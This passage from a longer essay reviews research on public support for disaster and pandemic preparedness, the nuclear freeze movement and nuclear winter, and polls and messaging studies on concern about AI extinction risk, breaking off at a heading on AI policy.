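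Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections, because some counties always vote for one party and some flood more often than others. They also adjusted for national swings. They found that the president's party did better where relief spending had risen. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's share of the county's vote, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

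Federal budgets followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Healy and Malhotra think voters' behaviour partly explains this.

They also estimated the return on preparedness spending. In their data, increasing that spending by 1 per cent (about $6.7 million) over two presidential terms was associated with a drop in disaster damage of 0.105 per cent (about $49.4 million) during the next term. Each dollar therefore saved roughly $7.37 within a single four-year term. Flood defences last longer than that, so Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar spent, after allowing for wear and for the lower value of later savings.

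Other writers often cite the $15 estimate without its margin of error, roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that additional projects would probably return less than those the government had already chosen. But the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, so it leaves out the value of any lives saved. Even a return of $3 on the dollar would be a good reason to spend more.

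Voters ignored preparedness spending even when projects were completed within a president's term, so long timelines alone don't explain the neglect. Healy and Malhotra also found no sign that voters notice only the biggest projects. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore be rewarding direct payments rather than relief in general. Little preparedness money went directly to individuals, so it is unclear from the data whether a grant to raise a family's house above flood level would also win votes.

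*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025) used more than 10,000 observations of candidates in elections from 1989 to 2021 and found that only recent disasters helped sitting American mayors. Voters who reward a quick response would produce this pattern, but the study didn't test whether they also ignore preparation.

### What voters say they want

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) presents the main challenge to the idea that voters are short-sighted. It reports surveys of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, and uses "prevention" to cover everything a government does before a disaster, including preparedness. In 2021, 69 per cent would have put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent would have done the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention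 first.

Survey respondents often agree with whatever sounds sensible, so Gilens and colleagues checked whether these opinions were real. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. Thirty per cent mentioned prevention and 33 per cent mentioned relief. Later in the survey, reading ten reasons to put relief first reduced people's support for prevention only modestly.

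The survey also described governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

This is the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections, but both results could be right. The survey's respondents had just been told what each governor had spent. In a real election, few people know who paid for the drains under their street, while a family that has received a relief cheque is unlikely to forget it. If so, people voted as they did because they hadn't heard about the preparation, not because they opposed it.

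The survey may still overstate how much people would reward prevention. It defined prevention as the government spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the spending works. Real voters don't know whether a flood wall, for example, is in the right place.

Referendums offer a partial check, because people vote on an actual project with a price. Gilens and colleagues found 11 statewide referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. One proposed $800 million for flood protection in Texas. Voters approved 82 per cent of the 11, compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. With so few cases the difference means little, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster. But the results make it hard to argue that voters reject preparedness when asked directly.

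Politicians seem to misjudge how much voters support disaster preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), describes a national study of state legislators and the public. After seeing what their state was spending, members of the public wanted, on average, about six times as much for both preparedness and relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators responded to what they thought voters wanted but were still more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness.

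In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the 2021 survey, says officials are wrong to fear a backlash. But he adds conditions that are demanding in American politics: the spending must not be wasteful, both parties should support the project, and officials should explain why it is needed.

Officials may also know what most voters want but have good reason to listen to a smaller group that contacts them more often. People whose houses have just flooded will call their representative every day until help arrives. Many more people might be flooded in the next 20 years, but they don't know who they are and rarely call.

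### Experience and information

Some people still prefer relief, and the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino wanted to know why. These people may never have been through a disaster, or may not know how much money preparation can save. In *Ready When the Big One Comes* (2021), Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief.

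People who had been through closed roads, evacuations, injuries or losses gave about the same amount to preparedness as people who hadn't. Bechtel and Mannino found the same when they used records of damage and injuries in each person's county. The most patient people, however, gave about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient.

Xu found that English donors gave more to climate charities after a flood in their own postcode, which seems to conflict with Bechtel and Mannino's result. But Xu followed the same people over several years, whereas Bechtel and Mannino compared different people at one time. A flood may also change what people do with their own money without changing what they want from the government.

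Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of the sample that preparation strongly reduces damage. As an example, they said experts believed that more investment beforehand could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who read nothing extra allocated an average of $44.4 million to preparedness. Those who read about Katrina allocated $5.25 million more, an increase of about 12 per cent. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

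So information helped a little, but a public campaign would probably achieve less, because this message was about as favourable to preparedness as a message could be. Cost information also had a weak effect. In a second experiment, cutting the price of a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage from $14 million to $2 million raised average support by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale.

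Voters' ignorance can't explain much of the imbalance in actual spending. Between 1985 and 2010, about 3 per cent of federal disaster money went to preparedness, but the typical person in the survey would have given preparedness 48 per cent without any persuasion.

### The preparedness paradox

Successful preparation can also reduce public support for preparing, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. If a government prepares well and a disaster does little harm, people may conclude that the danger was never serious and that the money was wasted.

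Suppose a city has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flood during a mayor's term, and the mayor builds flood gates that cut the chance to 2 per cent. Most likely, no flood comes, and voters see dry streets and a large bill. They can't tell whether the gates were worth building, because the streets would probably have stayed dry anyway. Out of every 98 terms without a flood, the gates prevented one in only 8. To judge the mayor fairly, voters have to know how likely a flood was beforehand, which takes much more effort to find out than whether one happened.

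*To Act or not to Act* (2020) analyses this problem with a game-theory model in which a leader knows more than the public about a possible disaster. She will lose the next election if it strikes, but voters may also punish her for precautions that they later judge unnecessary. In the model, a competent leader ignores what she privately knows about the danger when voters look ahead and try to work out which leader is more competent. She serves voters better if they simply judge her by what happened.

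The best-known example of the paradox is the year-2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate anything that depended on dates. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting the code, and the consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people decided the problem had been a false alarm.

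The sceptics have a serious case, since countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had few failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

Defenders of the effort reply that countries which started late benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for other customers, and that these countries often relied less on computers. The fault was real, and in Sheffield, England, it caused an uncorrected hospital computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

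Both sides are probably right about different systems. A bank that waited for its payment system to fail could have done enormous damage, while a small office could have coped with a wrong date on an invoice. We can't tell from the quiet New Year how much of the money was well spent, because it would have been just as quiet whether all of the work was necessary or only the most important tenth.

### Pandemics before and after 2020

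Pandemics are a good test of whether governments fail to prepare because they don't know about a danger, since governments knew about this one before 2020. Bechtel told WashU, the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, that infectious disease experts had been warning of an outbreak for years. In a popular 2015 talk, Bill Gates said the United States was not ready for the next epidemic. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

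Officials had also rehearsed for pandemics. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British simulation of an influenza pandemic. Its organisers concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. From January to August 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulation in which a new influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were confused about who was in charge and had too little equipment. That October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held Event 201, a simulation involving a new coronavirus.

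Before Covid-19, governments had paid for some preparation, but often for a different emergency. For much of the 2010s, nearly half the budget of the US emergency medical stockpile went to anthrax vaccine, according to a 2021 investigation by The New York Times. The stockpile released about 85 million protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and officials never replaced most of them. Federal grants to prepare hospitals fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza.

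Countries' preparedness scores were also a poor guide to how they fared in the Covid-19 pandemic. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries for its ability to deal with an epidemic, but more than a million Americans then died of Covid-19. Money for laboratories and masks may save few lives if leaders respond slowly or many people don't trust their advice.

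After 2020 the public knew about pandemics. In a 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, most Americans, including most Trump voters, said the government should have spent more on preparing for the pandemic. Bechtel believed the public had become more eager to invest in preparing for the next one. By 2023, though, support for more spending on disaster prevention in general had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. Support remained high, and a clear majority still put prevention ahead of relief.

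Budgets followed the old pattern more closely than public opinion did. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion to respond to and recover from Covid-19. In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65 billion pandemic preparedness plan, about 1.4 per cent as much, to be spent over seven to ten years. Congress never approved most of the plan's funding.

International funding has also fallen well short. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries would need an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare properly. Donors set up the Pandemic Fund that year, and its first two rounds of grants totaled about $885 million. This shortfall fits the public-goods problem, since early detection in a poor country protects everyone and each donor can hope that another will pay.

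Since then, governments have taken steps both toward and away from pandemic preparedness. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left the hardest part, how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, for later talks. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

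A lack of general awareness of pandemics probably wasn't the problem, because support for preparing remained high after 2020 and much of the money still didn't come. But the public also lacked knowledge of particular failures. The British government didn't publish its report on Exercise Cygnus until October 2020, and the draft report on Crimson Contagion was marked as not for disclosure. Voters who had read in 2017 that their hospitals couldn't cope would have had something definite to complain about, and journalists could have asked each year whether anyone had fixed it. Nobody can know whether that would have been enough, but it would at least have given ministers a reason to act before the pandemic, when only specialists were pressing them.

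### From support to action

Public support for preparing extends to the most extreme risks. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 New Zealanders. Sixty-six per cent wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 60 per cent wanted a dedicated agency to monitor them. Between 8 and 15 per cent were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support didn't differ much between left and right. Trust in scientists was the most consistent predictor of support.

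New Zealand has good reason to plan for nuclear war. It is far from likely targets, so it has a better chance than most countries of getting through one, but its farms depend on imported fuel. The government already plans for earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and severe space weather, and Kerr and colleagues want it to cover the other catastrophic risks.

Survey respondents can agree that the government should have a plan without giving anything up. Americans in the study by Coleman and colleagues were similarly willing to call extinction risk society's top priority, until they had to rank it against healthcare and poverty. The New Zealand result suggests that a government could set up an agency without much opposition, but not that many people would change their vote if it did nothing.

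Research on climate change offers better evidence on what gets people to act politically. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 short messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans. A control group watched a video about tying knots. Everyone could then take several actions for the climate, some requiring much more effort than others. The researchers delivered the letters people wrote to their representatives and supplied the money people could donate.

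| Action | Share of the control group |
|---|---|
| Committed to supporting climate-friendly politicians | 68% |
| Committed to attending a climate march | 65% |
| Donated money to an environmental organisation | 49% |
| Wrote a letter to a representative | 41% |
| Reported signing up for a climate group's newsletter | 22% |
| Reported signing a petition | 19% |

The share who committed to marching was more than three times the share who reported signing a petition, which takes about a minute. Most of those who committed will surely never march. The 41 per cent who wrote letters are more impressive, but they were taking a paid survey that prompted them to write. Outside a survey, a person has to think of writing and find out where to send the letter.

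The most consistently effective message combined examples of successful climate campaigns with the claim that taking part would make people happier. It raised overall scores by 6 percentage points for political action and 10 for raising public awareness. An appeal to keep America's natural places pure and sacred did nearly as well and also increased donations. Messages that combined danger and injustice with possible solutions did less well. This fits the earlier evidence that people are more likely to protect themselves if they believe the protection will work.

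The message that increased letter-writing the most presented protecting the environment as patriotic. It raised the share of people who wrote from 41 to about 47 per cent. Goldwert and colleagues contacted everyone again two weeks later and found no difference between the groups, but only a quarter of the participants replied, so the follow-up could have missed a lasting effect.

One extra letter for every 17 people would be a lot if a campaign could achieve it outside a survey. Politicians who wrongly think their voters don't care about preparation can learn from letters what they wouldn't learn from a general rise in public concern. Goldwert and colleagues didn't track whether any representative changed position after receiving the letters. That is harder to establish, and the history of campaigns on nuclear weapons and AI is useful here.

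## What public warnings about nuclear war and AI have changed

In the early 1980s, the largest American campaign against nuclear weapons changed how President Ronald Reagan talked about nuclear war and gave his government a political reason to negotiate. The campaign never won the policy it asked for, and historians disagree about how much it contributed to the treaties that followed. Warnings about AI have also reached a wide public, and most Americans now say they are concerned. But AI policy has both tightened and loosened since 2023, and it is hard to tell how much public concern has influenced it.

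### Civil defence

Some of the earliest mass warnings about nuclear war came from governments, which wanted people to prepare for a war rather than campaign against one. In 1953 American television showed an atomic test in Nevada nationwide. On the Media's *The Day After, Today* describes "Doom Town", a mock neighbourhood that officials built near the blast to show viewers what the bomb did to houses, home shelters and cars. They filled it with dummies posed as families. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy urged Americans to prepare fallout shelters, but few families built one.

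By the early 1980s this kind of advice was making people angry. Thomas Jones, a defence official under Reagan, said people could survive in ditches covered with doors and earth, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, treats such remarks as an attempt to calm a frightened public. In a poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. In Britain, the government's 1980 preparedness booklet, *Protect and Survive*, prompted the historian E. P. Thompson to write *Protest and Survive*, a pamphlet that drew people into work on prevention by helping to revive the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

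Some of the advice was sound, however, especially to shelter indoors from fallout. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* (2020) describes a survey experiment that tested whether Americans can learn this from a short message. The researchers showed some participants official-style advice in formats such as an infographic, a television news report or a public service video, and showed a control group nothing.

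Every format helped people remember the recommended action and made them more confident, and the infographics worked best. People who had seen a message were also less likely to say they would evacuate or go out to find their families, either of which could expose them to fallout. But these were only intentions, and a parent whose child is at school across town may go out anyway, as parents in Japan drove towards the sea in 2011. Still, many people who received Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 complained that they hadn't known what to do, and a message like this would have told them.

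### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted to show that the government's talk of survival was false. Farmers in the film scoff at official advice to scrape off the poisoned topsoil, and most of the main characters are dead or dying by the end.

Campaigners and conservatives both expected the film to change people's minds. Anti-nuclear groups organised viewing parties and sent out discussion guides, and one campaigner boasted that the ABC network was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "public hysteria". Doctors cleared their schedules for the next day, and volunteers staffed telephone lines for distraught viewers.

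The telephone hotlines set up for viewers of *The Day After* stayed mostly quiet. Overpeck reports a George Washington University poll in which support for a nuclear freeze was the same after the film as before. In another poll, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies afterwards. Support for the freeze was already above 70 per cent, so it had limited room to rise. Viewers also tended to interpret the film in line with what they already believed. A couple who favoured deterrence told a television interviewer it was propaganda, while a couple who favoured disarmament hoped it would wake everyone up.

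Polls about policy may have missed other effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought more about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving it lower and had less desire to survive. They also felt less able to help prevent a war. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

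That last result doesn't fit easily with protection motivation theory, which predicts that people who feel less able to cope will be less inclined to act. One possible explanation is that campaigners had accompanied the film with meetings, petitions and telephone numbers, so people knew of something to do even if they doubted it would work. Another is that intending to act takes no effort. Schofield and Pavelchak didn't find that the film had turned intentions into a lasting movement, and the freeze campaign was declining within a few years.

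Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the weeks of publicity, which is plausible, but Soviet negotiators also walked out of talks on missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast. A before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of the film from the effect of that news.

In a smaller study, *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985), 63 students felt more negative about nuclear weapons after seeing the film. Students who hadn't seen it became somewhat more favourable to nuclear warfare over the same period. Steyaert had expected the film to weaken students' intention to oppose nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing a way out. Most other studies of the film had different results, so this one is weak evidence.

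The most important viewer of *The Day After* was President Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". GBH's *Forty years after 'The Day After'* (2023) describes a book by David Craig, a television producer and academic, which claims that the film helped end the Cold War. In an article also called *The Day After*, Craig (2023) links the film to Reagan's turn from confrontation towards negotiation, which historians call Reagan's reversal.

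The diary shows that the film affected Reagan, but not that it changed his policy. He concluded that America must do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war. He continued to pursue missile defence and to put new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan had also been saying since April 1982, a year and a half before he saw the film, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". People who fear nuclear war can still disagree about whether more or fewer missiles would prevent it.

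### The freeze movement

The nuclear freeze was a demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed it to peace groups in 1979. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how quickly it spread. By March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings had voted for it. That June nearly a million people rallied in New York, and in the autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. In five polls taken in 1983, support averaged 72 per cent and opposition 20 per cent.

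Despite this very broad public support, the nuclear freeze never became policy. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan beat them in 49 states. Many voters evidently liked the freeze but didn't base their vote on it. Some of this support was also tentative, since about as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze as said they wanted one.

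The movement had more success in slowing the MX, a new long-range missile. In December 1982 Congress refused to fund its immediate production. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the movement with that refusal and say that no modern president had lost such a vote before. Congress approved production the next year, though it later capped the number of missiles at 50.

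The White House took the movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had led officials from across the government in a campaign against it. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) describes a plan to split the freeze coalition by appealing to its religious supporters on abortion and school prayer. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement, but the FBI's findings contradicted him.

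### Whether public pressure moved Reagan

Wittner thinks the nuclear freeze movement changed Reagan's language and policies. He points out that Reagan began saying nuclear war must never be fought in a speech shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution. In the same speech, Reagan told protesters, "I'm with you". In autumn 1983, as protests spread on both sides of the Atlantic, he told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, maybe he should go and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. That remark is about the closest the record comes to a president saying that public pressure was affecting his plans. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of a book by the historian Henry Maar, also credits the movement with changing Reagan's language and policies.

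Others disagree. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that "we didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd" and that American strength had worked. Wittner sets out to refute this view in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, but Peterson says he gives the freeze movement too much credit. Peterson argues that Reagan treated the movement as a problem for his electoral coalition rather than a reason to change foreign policy, and that it had lost its force before the 1984 election. The movement had grown during a severe recession, when Reagan was cutting social programmes and raising military spending, so some of its support may have come from anger about the economy.

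Reagan may also have needed little persuading that nuclear weapons should be abolished. Peterson notes that Reagan belonged to a group with that aim in 1945. Public pressure could still have affected when he acted on it, or how openly.

The 1987 treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is the hardest case to interpret. Griffith (2025), in a review of the history *Dreams for a Decade*, points out that the treaty followed Reagan's "zero option", a proposal to eliminate these missiles rather than freeze them. Reagan first deployed hundreds of new missiles in Europe, against the protesters' wishes, and then gave them up in exchange for the Soviet ones. On this account, the protesters were wrong about how to eliminate the missiles.

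But the zero option owed something to protest. According to History News Network, the American official Richard Burt told the British activist Mary Kaldor over a drink in 1981, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners". One amused remark is weak evidence, but there is stronger evidence in the fact that Reagan's officials wanted a proposal that would answer criticism from European protesters, and chose this one. They meant to weaken the protesters, and six years later the proposal became a treaty. Without the protests, the United States would probably have offered something less ambitious, although it might have reached a different agreement anyway.

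### Whether it moved Gorbachev

The treaty also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, doctors and antiwar organisations. He had reason to flatter them, because he wanted Western public opinion on his side. But Western scientists did meet with his circle. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in those meetings, suggests in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that the freeze movement changed how Gorbachev saw the United States, because Soviet leaders had thought the military and arms industry ran the country and now saw Americans organising against both.

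In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok accepts that the antinuclear movement influenced Gorbachev but thinks his plans for reform and his personality mattered at least as much. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons to rebuild the economy. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 turned disarmament into a moral cause for him and other Soviet leaders. He also had the power to overrule his generals, and he removed many of them.

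The movement's influence is easier to trace in one decision Zubok cites. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and continued the halt until February 1987, even though the United States refused to join. The historian Matthew Evangelista credits disarmament activists abroad with the idea and especially with its continuation. Most Soviet citizens had no comparable way to press their government. Western activists reached Gorbachev largely through a few scientists who advised him, so the mass movement's influence on Soviet policy probably depended on those scientists.

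### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan publicly warned of another danger of nuclear war. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and chill much of the Earth for months, an effect they called nuclear winter. If they were right, a war could kill people in countries that had taken no part in it.

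Sagan had a large audience. He hired a public relations firm, toured campuses and explained the theory on the discussion programme that followed the film. Congress held hearings and ordered the Pentagon to study the subject. The Pentagon's 1985 report concluded that the danger only strengthened the case for existing policy (quoted at length in Scouras, Ice and Proper, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, 2024). The Pentagon reasoned that nuclear war must be prevented, so the United States must not relax its deterrent. Reagan had reached the same conclusion after watching the film.

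The historian Lawrence Badash concluded that nuclear winter did little to shape policy. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, gives it a larger role, mainly in the Soviet Union. Knoblauch (2014) explains in a review of that article that Congress largely ignored the theory while some Soviet leaders listened. Gorbachev later said he had known about the nuclear winter report when he took charge of the arsenal, and von Hippel told Retro Report that it had increased his concern. But the Soviet authorities kept the theory from the public and prosecuted Vladimir Brodsky, an activist who demonstrated to publicise it. Any effect the theory had on Soviet policy therefore came through leaders' knowledge of it rather than the public's.

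Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Scouras and colleagues explain that the results depend on which cities burn, how much fuel they contain and how high the smoke rises, and no one can test these directly. Most recent studies predict global effects even from a war between India and Pakistan, but one from Los Alamos found almost none. Scouras and colleagues think governments lost interest mainly because the Cold War ended, and partly because the proposed remedies were impractical and the scientists had mixed research with politics.

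Public memory of the nuclear winter theory has also faded. In January 2023 the researcher Paul Ingram surveyed 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. Only 9 per cent of Americans and 5 per cent of Britons said they knew a lot about nuclear winter from the 1980s. Even fewer said they knew a lot about it from recent news coverage or research.

### Ingram's experiment

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) also tested whether learning about nuclear winter changes what people want their governments to do. Half of the participants in each country spent a minute looking at two graphics about how many people might die in nuclear wars of different sizes. Everyone then read fictional news stories in which Russia explodes three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said how strongly they supported various responses, including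 a nuclear strike on Russia.

The announcement, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Opinion Poll Survey* (2023), gave support for nuclear retaliation as 16 per cent lower in the United States and 13 per cent lower in Britain among people who had seen the graphics. These are relative falls, and the difference in percentage points is much smaller:

| | Supported retaliation, no graphics | Supported retaliation, graphics | Difference |
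|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 3.6 points |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 2.9 points |

The graphics changed the answer of roughly one person in 30. The relative falls calculated from the counts are 17 and 14 per cent, slightly larger than the published figures.

A standard test on these counts doesn't show a statistically significant difference in either country alone, although Ingram describes the results as significant. Chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8 per cent of the time in the United States, 15 per cent in Britain, and about 2 per cent for the two countries together, so there probably was a small effect.

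The larger effects that Ingram reports in some groups need more caution. Support fell by about a third among American Democrats and British Conservatives, whose parties were then in government. The number of supporters among Democrats fell from 96 to 66, which is more than the whole American decline, because the number among all other Americans rose slightly, from 62 to 65. The graphics may have affected only Democrats, but with so many possible groups to compare, the difference could easily be due to chance.

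Another problem is that the graphics showed deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, so people may have reacted to the size of the toll rather than to nuclear winter. Ingram asked everyone how much the risk of global famine had affected their answers, which could have helped settle this, but he didn't publish the results. It also isn't obvious that lower support for retaliation makes war less likely. Ingram argues that informed decisions are safer, while the Pentagon argued in 1985 that an enemy must expect a response.

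### What Americans say about AI

Far more people now worry about AI than supported nuclear retaliation in Ingram's survey, but the polls measure different things. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compares this poll with other surveys. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought development was too fast, while only 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

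The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are very concerned with people who are only somewhat concerned. It doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, or what they would give up to prevent it. The AP-NORC figure includes anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast, whether because of extinction or because of jobs, schools or electricity bills. Neither poll shows where AI ranks against other problems, a comparison that made a large difference in Coleman and colleagues' survey.

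It is also hard to say how far concern has risen. In July 2023 a YouGov poll found that 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 73 per cent in 2026 answered a different question from a different pollster, so the two polls show that concern was common at both times but can't show a trend. Attitudes also vary by region. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

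### Which warnings about AI persuade people

If concern is already common, campaigners need to know what would make people act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warning of extinction is the wrong approach because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast technology can improve, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead.

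The researchers come from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They are campaigners who want the public to demand stricter AI policy, and they tested their advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling.

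Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call all of them important. But the ranking is relative, so a message in last place might still persuade many people. With three messages per theme, the wording of one can also strongly affect the theme's score. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average. Nobody in the test signed a petition or called a legislator. In separate discussion groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely thought of political action, and they assumed it was up to them to retrain.

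Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After* seems to contradict their argument, since a story about mass death drew an enormous audience. They explain that many viewers in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but they also say the film succeeded in changing opinion and policy, which the 1983 polls don't support. Their claim that people shut out reminders of death also fits poorly with Tannenbaum's review of fear appeals.

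Real votes offer some support for their advice. In November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that nearly all the results went against the industry. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These concrete complaints brought people to the polls, or at least gave voters a reason to vote against data centres.

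It is less clear whether such campaigns reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. A law that protects children from chatbots, or a town's refusal to host a data centre, does little by itself to keep humans in control of advanced AI. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will make AI a bigger political issue and so lead to broader rules, but their test doesn't show whether it would. Campaigners may be able to warn about both everyday harms and extinction, since warnings of extinction didn't reduce concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

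### An evening at Harvard

People may respond differently when they hear the argument that superhuman AI would cause human extinction at length. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

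*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, assuming companies faced little outside interference, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

That makes the change sound bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

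The pattern makes sense, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. But the groups are tiny, and people rated their familiarity only after the event, when the discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known. The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their initial median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though those researchers weren't asked to assume that companies went unimpeded.

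Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. The speaker and his host ran the second survey right after the talk, and nobody checked a month later whether respondents still held their new view or had acted on it. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 per cent, since almost everyone agreed at the start.

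### AI policy since 2023

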